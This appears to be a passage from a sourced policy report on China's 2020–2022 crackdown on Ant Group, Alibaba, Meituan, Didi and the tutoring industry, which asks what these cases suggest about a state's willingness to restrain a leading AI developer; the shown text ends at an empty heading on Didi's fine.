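# China's 2020–2022 technology crackdown and what it shows about a state's willingness to discipline its leading firms

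## What happened between 2020 and 2022, and which companies and agencies were involved?

Between November 2020 and the summer of 2022, the Chinese government acted against the country's largest internet companies in what English-language writers usually call the tech crackdown. Regulators stopped Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest on record, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba, the leading online retailer, 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion) and had the leading ride-hailing app, Didi, removed from app stores. They also limited children's online gaming to three hours in an ordinary week. The government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects as well, and most of that industry closed.

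Beijing had supervised these companies lightly as they grew and had helped some of them. The crackdown therefore bears on whether a government would act against its own leading AI developer. A government might hesitate because such a company may attract investment, serve the armed forces and add to national prestige, and because restricting it may let a foreign rival take the lead. China did act against firms it prized, and they lost more than US$1 trillion in market value, but it is less clear how far this example applies to AI. The Wire China places the crackdown and Beijing's later, very large investments in AI in one long pattern of policy shifts. If that is right, a government can punish one group of technology firms and invest heavily in another within a few years.

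### Terms

A champion is a domestic company that its government regards as a source of national strength and has protected or promoted. Protection can mean loose oversight, and TechCentral notes that the payments company Ant expanded dramatically during years of it. Protection can also be a favour, such as the payment licence that the central bank gave Ant's forerunner in 2011, among the first for a firm outside finance. Champions can also bring prestige, and a Chinese listing on a foreign exchange used to be a source of great national pride, according to Sydney Business Insights' *Facial recognition for gamers, app store bans for Didi*.

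China's internet companies were never the state's most favoured firms. Chi Hung Kwan points out in *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China* that private firms paid more than state-owned ones for land and capital and could not enter some industries. The state owned 97 of the 132 mainland companies in the 2021 Fortune Global 500. Every measure Kwan lists was imposed on private firms, while antitrust enforcement apparently left the state-owned banks alone, and those banks gained most from the restraints on Ant and its peers. The crackdown is therefore evidence of how Beijing treated companies it valued but did not own, and it might have treated a leading state-owned firm differently.

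The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, treated as one system of rule. This is almost literally true of some agencies, because since a reorganisation in 2018 many top bodies have had both a Party title and a state title, with the same staff working under both.

Disciplining a firm means imposing a real loss or restriction on it against its will, by law, order or pressure. This includes more than formal penalties. When the antitrust authority announced guidelines for internet companies, the combined market value of Tencent, Meituan and Alibaba immediately fell by about US$102 billion, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

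Democratic oversight means that elected governments restrain firms under published law and independent courts can overturn their decisions. Chinese regulators, by contrast, answer to the political leadership, which can start or stop an enforcement drive. A frontier AI laboratory develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; OpenAI and Anthropic are American examples.

### The companies

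The five companies that appear repeatedly in this account are all platform companies, meaning that their online services connect large groups of users, such as buyers and sellers or drivers and riders.

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment service with more than 1 billion users and 80 million shops in China. In the first half of 2020, small loans brought in 39.4% of Ant's revenue, more than the 35.9% from payments and business services, according to Kwan's figures. Outstanding consumer loans arranged through its platform totaled 1.732 trillion yuan in June. Investors expected the share offering to value the company at more than US$310 billion.

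Alibaba, from which Ant had split, is China's largest e-commerce company and owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. It was fined 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019.

Didi dominates ride-hailing. It had sales of 141.7 billion yuan in 2020 and, in the year to March 2021, 377 million active users and 13 million active drivers in China alone. It listed in New York in June 2021 at a valuation of US$68 billion.

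Tencent is China's largest online games provider. It also runs WeChat Pay, Alipay's main rival, and held 6.8% of Didi just before Didi's listing. Meituan, a food delivery company, had revenue of 114.7 billion yuan in 2020.

### The agencies

No single regulator ran the crackdown. The China Project, which sorted the events by agency, by sector and by official justification, found a wide spread in all three. Five agencies matter most:

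- The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, licenses payment companies and can order a firm with financial business to restructure under its supervision.
- The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) oversees share listings and can clear an offering or hold it up.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the antitrust authority since 2018, can fine a company, order it to stop a practice and penalise mergers that it failed to report. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2022) counts more than 100 penalties for unreported deals in 2021, over 80 of them involving platform companies.
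- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a joint party and state body for online content and data security, can open a security review, bar a service from registering new users, order app stores to remove it and impose fines.
- The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) licenses video games and can limit the hours in which minors play them.

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, rank above the agencies. Their General Offices can issue joint instructions to every ministry and local government, and in July 2021 they issued two, one on securities crime and cross-border listings and the other on tutoring.

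### The sequence of events

Kwan gives dates for the main actions up to August 2021. Metrobank Wealth Insights' *China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* reprints a Reuters timeline that covers the easing of 2022. The Chinese term "rectification" refers to the period in which a firm must change its business under a regulator's supervision.

| Date | What happened | Who acted | Instrument |
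|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Oct 2020 | Jack Ma, founder of Alibaba and Ant, criticises financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai | Ma | None |
| 2 Nov 2020 | Four financial regulators summon Ma and Ant executives; draft lending rules follow that night | PBOC, CSRC and two others | Summons, draft rule |
| 3 Nov 2020 | Ant's share offering stops two days before trading | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Listing approval |
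| Nov 2020 | Authorities call in 27 internet companies; draft antitrust guidelines for platforms appear | SAMR and others | Summons, draft rule |
| Dec 2020 | Alibaba and a Tencent subsidiary pay for unreported deals; an investigation of Alibaba opens | SAMR | Fine |
| 26 Dec 2020 | Ant receives orders to return to payments and form a financial holding company | PBOC and others | Rectification |
| 10 Apr 2021 | Alibaba incurs a penalty of 18.2 billion yuan | SAMR | Fine |
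| 29 Apr 2021 | Thirteen more platform companies with financial businesses, Tencent among them, receive guidance | PBOC and others | Rectification |
| 2 July 2021 | A security review of Didi opens two days after its New York listing; it may not register new users | CAC | Security review |
| 4 July 2021 | Didi's main app disappears from app stores | CAC | App removal |
| 24 July 2021 | For-profit tutoring in school subjects becomes illegal | Party and State Council General Offices | Ban |
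| 30 Aug 2021 | Minors may play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays | NPPA | Limit on hours |
| Oct 2021 | Meituan incurs a penalty of 3.4 billion yuan | SAMR | Fine |
| 17 May 2022 | Vice-Premier Liu He declares support for technology companies and their share listings | State Council | Public signal of easing |
| 7 June 2022 | Sixty new games receive approval | NPPA | Licence |
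| 10 June 2022 | Didi leaves the New York Stock Exchange | Didi, under pressure | Delisting |
| 21 July 2022 | Didi incurs a penalty of about 8 billion yuan | CAC | Fine |

The crackdown has no clear end date, because easing and punishment overlapped. Liu He offered his reassurance two months before the CAC fined Didi. Lilian Zhang, in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*, puts the end a year later, in July 2023, when Ant was fined nearly US$1 billion. Mid-2022 is the better date for the change of policy, because the Ant fine closed a case that had been open since 2020.

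### The tutoring ban

The harshest measure of the period fell on after-school training, an industry outside the five companies. Venture capital funds had put US$10.5 billion into Chinese online education in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *A year of living dangerously*. President Xi Jinping then called after-school training a "social problem", and officials turned their attention to it.

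The two General Offices jointly issued the new rules in the *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). Local authorities could approve no new companies teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education, and existing ones had to register as non-profit institutions. They could not raise money on the stock market or accept investment from listed companies. Foreign investors could not take a stake, even through the contractual structures that Chinese internet companies use to get round limits on foreign ownership. Classes could not take place at weekends, on public holidays or in school vacations. Online lessons could last no more than 30 minutes and had to end by 9 p.m.

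The education ministry publicly justified the tutoring rules by citing high prices, misconduct and pressure on pupils and parents, and expected the burden to fall within one year and significantly within three, according to China Daily's *Wide-ranging guideline to rein in tutoring sector* (2021). On the day the rules were issued, 120 large tutoring companies, including the market leaders New Oriental and TAL, joined an industry association in publicly pledging to carry them out.

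Chinese governments had been trying to lighten schoolwork since 1988, without much effect. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, report that a main explanation is that the earlier rules were vague and hard to monitor. The 2021 policy set numerical limits that a local inspector could check. Pupils in the first two years of primary school were to have no written homework, those in the next four years at most an hour on average, and those in junior middle school at most 90 minutes.

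The ban succeeded in closing companies. Chinese education stocks lost nearly 60% of their value on the day of the announcement. By the end of February 2022, the number of companies offering classroom tutoring had dropped from about 124,000 to 9,728, and the number offering online courses from 263 to 34, according to education ministry figures that Feng reported. These figures count only registered businesses, not tutors who kept teaching privately.

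Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the damage in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*. Because the ban applied everywhere, they used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in cities with many school-age children, where the tutoring market had been larger, with the change in cities that had fewer. For every additional 10,000 children, a city lost about 50 more education job openings a month. Their national estimates are more than 3 million lost openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in lost value-added tax over 18 months. They acknowledge that scaling up to the whole country is a rough calculation, and these totals are less reliable than the difference between cities. Arts and sports schools also shrank, even though official policy encouraged them, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business.

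For families, the outcome was nearly the opposite of what Beijing intended. Liu and colleagues surveyed households and measured enforcement in each city by counting official documents and news articles about it. Stricter enforcement was associated with more children in private tutoring and higher household spending, because parents replaced classes with individual tutors, who work in homes and are much harder to police than shopfront businesses. Average school results did not change. Parents in the poorest quarter of households did not buy more tutoring but spent more time helping with homework, and their children's results still got worse. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and counting documents is an indirect way to measure enforcement, but the mechanism is plausible.

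### Four tests

AI laboratories differ from tutoring chains and shopping sites in many ways, so Beijing's action against those companies shows little by itself about how it would treat an AI laboratory. Four questions make the cases easier to compare, and the tutoring ban provides an initial answer to each.

1. Could the state act? It needs legal powers, an agency able to use them and some hold over the firm that does not depend on the firm's consent. In tutoring it had all of these, since companies needed official approval to operate.

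2. Was it willing? Powers often lie unused, and the test is whether leaders accepted a serious cost to something they valued. Here the ban is weaker evidence than its severity suggests. Investors and employees lost heavily, but Xi had already called the industry a problem, so the leadership was giving up something it had come to dislike. Ant, Alibaba and Didi are harder cases and tell more.

3. What did it act for? A government may restrain a company to protect the public, to shelter state-owned competitors or to punish a founder who defied it. The motive affects what can be predicted. A state that moves only when someone challenges its authority may leave a dangerous but obedient laboratory alone. For tutoring the stated aims were lighter schoolwork and lower costs for families, and the detail of the rules fits them.

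4. Did it get the result it wanted? Obedience by the firm and success of the policy need separate answers. Most tutoring companies closed within eight months, while the spending that the ban was supposed to bring down went up on Liu and colleagues' estimates.

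## How was Ant Group's share offering stopped?

When the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, the company already had permission to list, had set its share price and had taken applications from investors. Draft lending rules published the night before threatened its largest source of revenue, arranging loans.

### Ant's lending business

Ant offered consumers two kinds of credit in the Alipay app. Huabei worked much like a credit card, with up to 40 days free of interest, and Jiebei made cash loans for larger purchases. Neither required collateral. Most loans cost no more than 0.04% a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, or about 15% a year. Ant also arranged loans for small businesses.

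Most of the money for the loans came from banks. Ant found the borrower and used its data and software to assess the risk. A partner bank made its own decision on whether to lend, and supplied the funds. Ant charged the bank a fee linked to the amount outstanding. It gave no guarantee, so the bank bore the loss if the borrower failed to pay. About 100 banks took part, including the large state-owned ones. Other loans went to investors through securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling securities backed by the repayments.

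In its Hong Kong prospectus of 27 October 2020, Ant Group reported that loans outstanding through its platform totalled 2.154 trillion yuan at the end of June, more than triple the 647 billion yuan at the end of 2017. About 98% of the 2020 total had been underwritten by partner institutions or securitised by Ant, and Ant's own licensed subsidiaries held the rest.

Ant profited from this arrangement while putting up little of the money. Its credit business brought in 28.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, of which only 1.4 billion was net interest from its own lending subsidiaries. The other 95% was mostly fees, equal to roughly 2.6% of outstanding loans a year.

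Regulators and Ant disagreed about whether this made Ant a financial company. Its chairman, Eric Jing, told investors in the prospectus that Ant was a technology company, "not a financial institution". A bank has to hold capital to absorb losses on its loans, but Ant held very little against the loans it arranged for others. A company that earns fees on all of the lending and bears 2% of the losses also has a weak incentive to turn away risky borrowers. Ant argued that the banks made their own credit decisions and would stop working with it if its assessments proved poor. But that check depends on the banks' ability to judge customers they know mainly through Ant's data.

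### What the 30% minimum would have meant

The draft rules of 2 November applied to online microlenders, companies licensed to make small loans over the internet without taking deposits. A microlender that made a loan jointly with a bank would have to provide at least 30% of the money. Two of Ant's subsidiaries held microlending licences.

The table applies that minimum to Ant's loans at the end of June 2020.

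| Loans | Total | Ant's share at about 2% | Ant's share at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loan | 10,000 yuan | 200 yuan | 3,000 yuan |
| All consumer loans | 1,732 billion yuan | 35 billion yuan | 520 billion yuan |
| All consumer and small-business loans | 2,154 billion yuan | 43 billion yuan | 646 billion yuan |

Ant would have had to fund 15 times as much as before on the whole balance, an increase of about 603 billion yuan. Its total equity was 215 billion yuan. The share offering was to raise about US$35 billion, or about 230 billion yuan, which would have covered less than two-fifths of the increase.

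The 646 billion yuan is an upper limit because the minimum applied only to joint loans, and some of the balance consisted of securitised loans or loans funded entirely by a bank. MYbank, an online bank in which Ant held a stake, also supplied some of the small-business lending and was subject to banking rules.

Shareholders would not have had to provide all the money either, because microlenders can borrow part of what they lend. To fund 646 billion yuan of loans, Ant's microlenders would have needed about 129 billion yuan of capital if they had borrowed four yuan for every yuan of their own, which is still 60% of the group's equity.

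Ant could instead have arranged fewer loans. At a 30% share, the 43 billion yuan it was already funding would have supported only about 144 billion yuan of joint loans, one-fifteenth of the actual balance. Either way, Ant would have become more like a bank, and investors usually pay less for a bank's profits than for those of a fast-growing technology company.

### From approval to suspension

Ant filed to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 25 August 2020, as Chen (2020) reported in *Billionaire Jack Ma's Ant Group files for IPO*. The CSRC, the securities regulator, cleared the Shanghai offering unusually fast, in about two months. It wanted a large domestic listing to support investor confidence as relations with the United States worsened. On 21 October Ant published its Shanghai prospectus and planned to take subscriptions eight days later, according to Fortune's *Investors in what could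 be world's biggest IPO must commit* (2020).

Meanwhile, the central bank (PBOC) was tightening its control of companies like Ant. On 11 September the State Council decided that certain companies owning several kinds of financial business would need the PBOC's approval as financial holding companies. The PBOC published detailed requirements the same day, covering capital, the source of shareholders' money, dealings between related companies, and barriers to stop losses spreading from one business to another. The decision took effect on 1 November and gave existing companies a year to apply.

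Ant told investors about these rules and how it planned to comply. It would put its licensed financial businesses under one wholly owned subsidiary, which would apply to the PBOC. The parent company, which collected the fees from banks, would stay outside the new rules. Ant warned that it might have to change this plan.

Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a financial conference in Shanghai, on 24 October, six weeks after the September rules. He argued that traditional financial regulation did not suit internet finance and held back innovation. Asiamoney's *Financial regulation* reports that he called the big state banks "pawnshops" and said that regulators did not understand technology. Pawnshops lend only against collateral, whereas Ant used its data to make unsecured loans, so Ma was also defending his own company's method.

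The offering went ahead for another week. Ant opened the Hong Kong sale on 27 October at HK$80 a share, which valued the company at HK$2.43 trillion. It closed applications on 30 October, and trading was to start on 5 November.

About a week after the speech, the Financial Stability and Development Committee, which coordinated the financial regulators, held an emergency meeting. The committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, called for stricter oversight of financial technology. On 2 November the PBOC, the CSRC, the banking and insurance regulator and the foreign exchange regulator summoned Ma, Jing and Ant's chief executive, Simon Hu. Ma had no seat on Ant's board, but he controlled 50.52% of its shares.

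The suspension came the next day. According to Ant Group's *Suspension of the H Share Listing* (2020), regulators told the company that it "may not meet listing qualifications or disclosure requirements" because of recent changes in regulation and the interview with Ma and the executives.

The authorities had created both grounds themselves within the previous few days, and the lending rules were still a draft. Even so, the disclosure argument had some merit, because investors had applied for shares based on a prospectus written before the 30% minimum appeared, and the minimum could have greatly reduced Ant's profits. An impartial regulator might well have stopped the sale until Ant explained the effect. But a revised prospectus would have solved that problem within months, and Ant has still not listed nearly six years later, so disclosure cannot be the full explanation.

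The Hong Kong offering was also suspended, although Ant had told investors that neither the Shanghai nor the Hong Kong sale was conditional on the other. Its notice attributed the Hong Kong suspension to the one in Shanghai and identified no separate fault in the Hong Kong sale. Applicants received their money and fees back, without interest, in two batches on 4 and 6 November, as set out in Ant Group's *Suspension of the H Share Listing and Refund of Application Monies* (2020).

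The state stopped the largest share sale ever planned by withdrawing Ant's permission to list. It did not have to prove that Ant had broken a law or win a case in court. Ant could survive this because it had 71 billion yuan in cash and cash equivalents and had made a profit of 21.9 billion yuan in six months. The immediate losers were shareholders who had expected to own part of a listed company.

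By stopping the listing, the state also gave up a record offering in Shanghai and Hong Kong, after Ma had taken Alibaba to New York in 2014. Beijing acted even though Ant was under threat from abroad. Ant's prospectus disclosed press reports from October 2020 that the US State Department had proposed adding it to a trade blacklist. Stopping the listing is stronger evidence of the state's willingness to discipline its leading firms than the tutoring ban is, because the listing served aims that parts of the Chinese government had been promoting only days earlier.

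### Why the authorities acted

Accounts of the halt give three main motives: fear of financial risk, anger at Ma's speech, and concern about who would profit from the offering.

#### Financial risk

Most of the evidence for financial risk is in public documents. Ant's figures show how fast its lending had grown and how little of it Ant funded. The September rules show that the PBOC and the State Council were already tightening control before Ma spoke. In its prospectus, Ant also listed a notice tightening regulation of small-loan companies, new rules on banks' online lending, and a lower legal ceiling on private lending rates. It warned that regulators might raise capital requirements or limit how far banks could rely on a single platform.

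Ezubao, a Chinese website that claimed to match lenders with borrowers, had recently defrauded more than 900,000 people of nearly 50 billion yuan, and its collapse led to protests. Unlike Ezubao, Ant had real borrowers and established banks as partners, but officials had reason to worry about fast-growing lenders that no regulator clearly oversaw.

Financial risk does not explain the timing well. Regulators could have studied Ant's accounts when it filed in August and published the lending rules before the CSRC cleared the sale. Poor coordination between the CSRC and the PBOC may account for part of the delay, but not for why the whole system acted within ten days of the speech.

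#### The speech

The timing is the main evidence that Ma's speech mattered. Ant had passed its official checks when he spoke, and the offering was stopped ten days later. Regulators' decision to summon Ma also fits this explanation, although his control of the company was an ordinary reason to call him in.

The evidence that Xi Jinping made the decision is weaker. Jing Yang and Lingling Wei, citing unnamed sources, reported in the Wall Street Journal on 12 November 2020 that Xi had personally stopped the offering. Ant's notice refers only to "relevant regulators". The report is plausible because the CSRC had approved an offering that the PBOC distrusted, and someone senior to both probably had to settle the matter. Even if Xi gave the order, that would not show whether he was angry with Ma, worried about Ant's loans, or both.

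The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, disputes the idea that the affair was mainly an attack on Ma. She points out that American and European authorities were also acting against large technology companies at the time. In her view, China's reasons for regulating them were not exceptional, but its officials were distinctive in tolerating problems for a long time and then acting very harshly. Her argument explains the pressure on Ant better than it explains the date of the halt, since the American and European investigations had been under way for some time and do not show why Beijing acted on 3 November in particular.

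The draft lending rules also suggest that the speech was not the only cause. Officials would have struggled to write such detailed rules in nine days, so they had probably started earlier. Most likely, regulators already meant to restrict Ant, and the speech made leaders act before the listing instead of after it. If Ant's founder had been more careful, trading might have begun on 5 November, with the new rules coming later at the expense of people who had just bought shares.

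#### Who would profit

In February 2021, Wei reported in the same newspaper that the authorities had blocked the offering after an investigation into who was likely to benefit. Zhang cites that report as one source of speculation about conflict between factions in the Chinese elite. If the report is right, leaders may have objected to some of the people who stood to profit from the offering.

The public record confirms that a great deal of money was at stake, but not whether China's leaders objected to any of the shareholders. Under Ant's published terms, holders of securities in its international subsidiary, including overseas investors who had bought in during 2018, were to receive a total of 3.26 billion Hong Kong shares, worth about HK$260 billion at the offer price. China's sovereign wealth fund and a large state insurer, which had invested in 2015, also stood to gain.

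Later events give this explanation little support. The PBOC's December 2020 rectification orders dealt with Ant's business and governance and did not publicly single out any investor for removal. Leaders may have had a private concern that never appeared in an order, but the case for it still depends on unnamed sources.

### Ant after the halt

In April 2021 Ant applied to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the supervision of China's central bank, the PBOC. This went much further than its plan of the previous autumn, which would have put only one subsidiary under the bank's supervision.

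The consumer loans moved into a separate licensed lender, Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, which opened in June 2021. Ant owns 50% of it. In August 2025, Caixin Global's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market With 275 Million Debut Issue* (2025) reported that the lender was selling its first bonds, worth 2 billion yuan, from an approved quota of 15 billion. Ant therefore still profits from consumer credit, but through a company that raises money for its own loans and is directly supervised by financial regulators.

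Ma lost control of Ant in January 2023. He had owned only 34% of the small firm at the top of Ant's ownership structure, but agreements with three colleagues had let him direct more than half of the group's votes. Ant ended that arrangement, which cut his share of the votes to about 6%, and no shareholder now controls the company. The change did not by itself take away his financial stake. Chinese officials praised it as an improvement in transparency, but it is unclear how far they had demanded it. After the speech, Ma made only occasional public appearances until his prominent return in 2025.

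In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan (about US$985 million) for breaking rules on corporate governance, consumer protection and money laundering. The fine equalled about a third of Ant's profit in the first half of 2020, but was small compared with the loss of the offering and the changes to the lending business.

Ant has since partly recovered. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (May 2025) reported that Ant had completed the waiting period Hong Kong requires between a change of control and a listing. Its estimated profit for 2024 had risen again but was far below the 2020 level, and its valuation had shrunk. Ant said in December 2024 that it had no immediate plans to list.

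The company has moved towards businesses less exposed to China's lending rules. It spent 23.45 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, with a focus on AI, and released its own language models in March 2025. It also gave several divisions their own boards in 2024. One of them, the Singapore-based payments company Ant International, has been preparing a Hong Kong listing, according to Caixin Global. In July 2026 Ant International raised US$1.2 billion from investors including Ant Group and Alibaba, while Ant Group remained unlisted.

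## How were Alibaba and Didi punished, and how closely did regulators follow the law?

The authorities stopped Ant's listing without accusing the company of breaking a law. They formally accused and fined Alibaba and Didi, so those two cases can be checked against the law. The antitrust authority, SAMR, fined Alibaba under a law dating from 2008 and published its reasons at length. The internet regulator, the CAC, barred Didi from signing up new customers before announcing any finding. A year later it fined Didi, mainly under a law that had not yet been passed when the case began.

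### Alibaba's "choose one of two" demand

Alibaba demanded that merchants sell on its shopping sites or on a rival's, but not both, a practice known as "choose one of two." In June 2019 the appliance maker Galanz accused Alibaba's site Tmall of removing Galanz products from search results after the company refused to leave a rival site, Pinduoduo, according to TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021). That October, Alibaba's head of public relations called the matter "a non-issue." In November the market regulator reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that forcing merchants into exclusive deals was illegal, but it did not open a case against Alibaba for another year.

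SAMR later found that Alibaba had been making the demand since 2015. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* describes how it worked. Some merchants signed exclusive agreements, and some of the largest agreed orally. Alibaba also restricted merchants from joining sales promotions on other sites. It monitored their activity there and rewarded those that complied, while those that didn't could be dropped from Alibaba's promotions or ranked lower in its search results.

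The practice hurt rival sites most when it involved well-known brands. Those brands attract shoppers, and merchants go where the shoppers are, so a rival without the brands would struggle to attract other merchants too.

### The case against Alibaba

According to Slaughter and May, SAMR raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Its officials questioned staff, took evidence from competing sites and merchants, and obtained minutes of executive meetings and messages from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat service. These details come from BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre's *Решение Главного государственного управления КНР по регулированию рынков об административном наказании* (2021), a Russian translation of SAMR's decision.

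Chinese law forbids a dominant company from requiring its trading partners to deal only with it, unless it has a good reason. To find the exclusive deals illegal, SAMR therefore had to define the market and show that Alibaba dominated it.

Alibaba wanted the market to include only sites where businesses sell to consumers. SAMR also included sites where individuals sell to each other, because the service is much the same and a site can switch between the two by changing its rules. SAMR's decision spends 16 paragraphs on this point, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, which translates the main passages.

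SAMR found that Alibaba earned 71% of the service revenue of China's ten main online retail platforms in 2019, and that its sites handled 62% of all online retail sales by value. Alibaba replied that new competitors kept entering, that outside payment and delivery services had made entry easier, and that merchants had more sales channels than before. SAMR's figures partly support this argument. Alibaba's share of sales had fallen from 76% in 2015, so SAMR overstated its case when it called the share fairly stable. But Alibaba still handled well over half of all sales, and SAMR found that 98% of its customers came back from one year to the next, so few merchants could afford to leave.

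On 6 April 2021 SAMR told Alibaba what penalty it intended to impose and that the company had the right to respond and to request a hearing. Alibaba gave up these rights, and SAMR issued its decision on 10 April, 107 days after the raid.

### How SAMR calculated the fine

The Anti-Monopoly Law allows a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. Within that range, the authority has to weigh the nature, extent and duration of the offence. Mondaq's *Alibaba fined 18.2 billion yuan for monopoly* reports that SAMR cited these factors. SAMR used Alibaba's sales within China in 2019, the last full year before it opened the case, and chose a rate of 4%. The table shows how large the fine would have been at other rates, both for Alibaba and for Meituan, which SAMR fined six months later.

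| Rate | Alibaba (2019 sales of 455.7 billion yuan) | Meituan (2020 sales of 114.7 billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (minimum) | 4.56 billion | 1.15 billion |
| 3% | 13.67 billion | **3.44 billion (actual fine)** |
| 4% | **18.23 billion (actual fine)** | 4.59 billion |
| 10% (maximum) | 45.57 billion | 11.47 billion |

Chinese authorities rarely set fines near the legal maximum, which weakens the argument of some commentators that Alibaba's penalty was lenient because it could have been two and a half times as large. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）* (2022), the official report on antitrust enforcement in 2021, lists 11 penalties for abuse of a dominant position, with a median rate of 2%. Only a water company in Yunnan, at 6%, received a higher rate than Alibaba, and a small drug supplier received the same rate. SAMR was gentler with Alibaba in one respect, as it confiscated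 no illegal gains from the company, while authorities did so in five of the 11 cases.

Alibaba's fine was far larger in absolute terms than any in an earlier case. The previous record, set in 2015, was 6.088 billion yuan, according to Xie's *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision*. Alibaba's fine made up 77% of the penalties that Chinese antitrust authorities collected for 2021.

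Alibaba could afford the fine, and its executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusive deals would materially affect the e-commerce business. The company accepted the penalty "with sincerity" in *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community*. Two days later, its executive vice chairman, Joseph Tsai, said it did not plan to appeal, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Alibaba Group slapped with US$2.8bn antitrust fine, no plans to appeal*.

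### Three years of supervision

SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop restricting merchants and to report on its progress within 15 days. It also issued an "administrative guidance" document with 16 requirements, many of which had little to do with exclusive deals. Alibaba had to report mergers that met the legal threshold, make its search rankings neutral, avoid unfairly high fees, handle complaints better and open its services further to those of other companies.

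SAMR had investigated one practice but used the case to supervise much of Alibaba's business, without having to prove that Alibaba had broken the law in each of these other areas. The guidance had early effects. Alibaba and its rival Tencent had long kept each other's services off their platforms, but they agreed to launch Alibaba's discount shopping service inside Tencent's WeChat app.

Alibaba had to submit a rectification plan by 30 April 2021 and a compliance report at the end of each of the next three years. SAMR announced on 30 August 2024 that the rectification was complete. It found that Alibaba had stopped its monopolistic practices and greatly improved its compliance systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Compliance evaluation of Alibaba's rectification process*, though SAMR was judging the success of its own policy. *Alibaba completes rectification under guidance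 of top market regulator* (2024), published by the Party newspaper Global Times, reported that observers saw the industry "returning to the right track".

Within days of the Alibaba decision, SAMR and two other agencies summoned 34 technology companies and told them to make their business practices comply with the law.

### Meituan

SAMR opened its case against Meituan in April 2021 and decided it on 8 October. Since 2018, Meituan had pressed restaurants into exclusive deals by charging different commission rates and delaying when some restaurants appeared on its app. It also took deposits from restaurants that agreed to work only with Meituan.

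Meituan's 3% rate was lower than Alibaba's, but SAMR also made it return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits. The fine and refund together cost Meituan 4.73 billion yuan, or 4.1% of its 2020 sales. The refund went to businesses that the practice had harmed, while merchants on Alibaba's sites received nothing from Alibaba's fine.

As with Alibaba, SAMR based the fine on sales from the year before it opened the case, set the rate well below the maximum and gave the company a list of changes to make. The Anti-Monopoly Bureau reported that "choose one of two" demands by platforms had basically stopped by the end of 2021. If that is accurate, SAMR achieved its stated aim much more fully than the education ministry did with the tutoring ban.

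### Didi's listing and the security review

A few weeks before Didi listed in New York, the CAC asked the company to delay the listing and examine its data security thoroughly, according to press reports. Officials reportedly feared that foreigners might gain access to Didi's data. The CAC did not order a delay, and Didi, under pressure from investors to go ahead, listed on 30 June 2021.

The CAC announced a cybersecurity review on 2 July and barred Didi from registering new users. Two days later, it had app stores remove Didi's main app, and the removals eventually covered 25 apps, according to Compliance Week. Existing customers could still order rides.

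The legal basis for the cybersecurity review of Didi was weak. The published rules covered operators of critical infrastructure that bought network equipment and services. They did not require a company like Didi to pass a review before listing abroad. The CAC later added that requirement for platforms holding the data of more than a million users, effective February 2022. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls the review an "unusual expansion" of the system.

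The restrictions cost Didi more than the eventual fine. The company lost about US$38 billion in market value within a month, over 30 times the fine. It could not register new users again until January 2023, six months after the case officially ended. Didi announced in May 2022 that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange, and left on 10 June. It described the delisting as voluntary, but Lu has little doubt that Chinese officials pressed for it.

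### The CAC's findings

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The CAC published a short announcement and answers to reporters' questions, which Webster (2022) translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*.

The CAC listed 16 violations under eight headings. Didi had collected about 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million pieces of facial recognition data. It had stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC counted 64.7 billion pieces of illegally handled information in all.

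That total combines different kinds of violation. Some 54 billion of the items, or 83%, came from Didi analysing, without clearly telling passengers, where they were likely to travel. A ride-hailing company has an obvious use for such analysis, and the fault was the lack of notice. The screenshots and identity numbers were a tiny part of the total but are harder to excuse.

The CAC gave five grounds for a severe penalty:

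- Didi had neglected its legal duties and had not fully corrected its faults when told to.
- The violations had gone on for seven years, from June 2015.
- They had seriously harmed users' privacy.
- The amount of data was enormous and included sensitive information.
- The violations were of many kinds and involved several apps.

The regulator also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and of activities that seriously affected national security. It kept the details of the security findings secret, and China Media Project notes that Chinese press coverage did not supply them either. Neither the announcement nor the answers mentioned Didi's New York listing.

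### Was Didi's fine the legal maximum?

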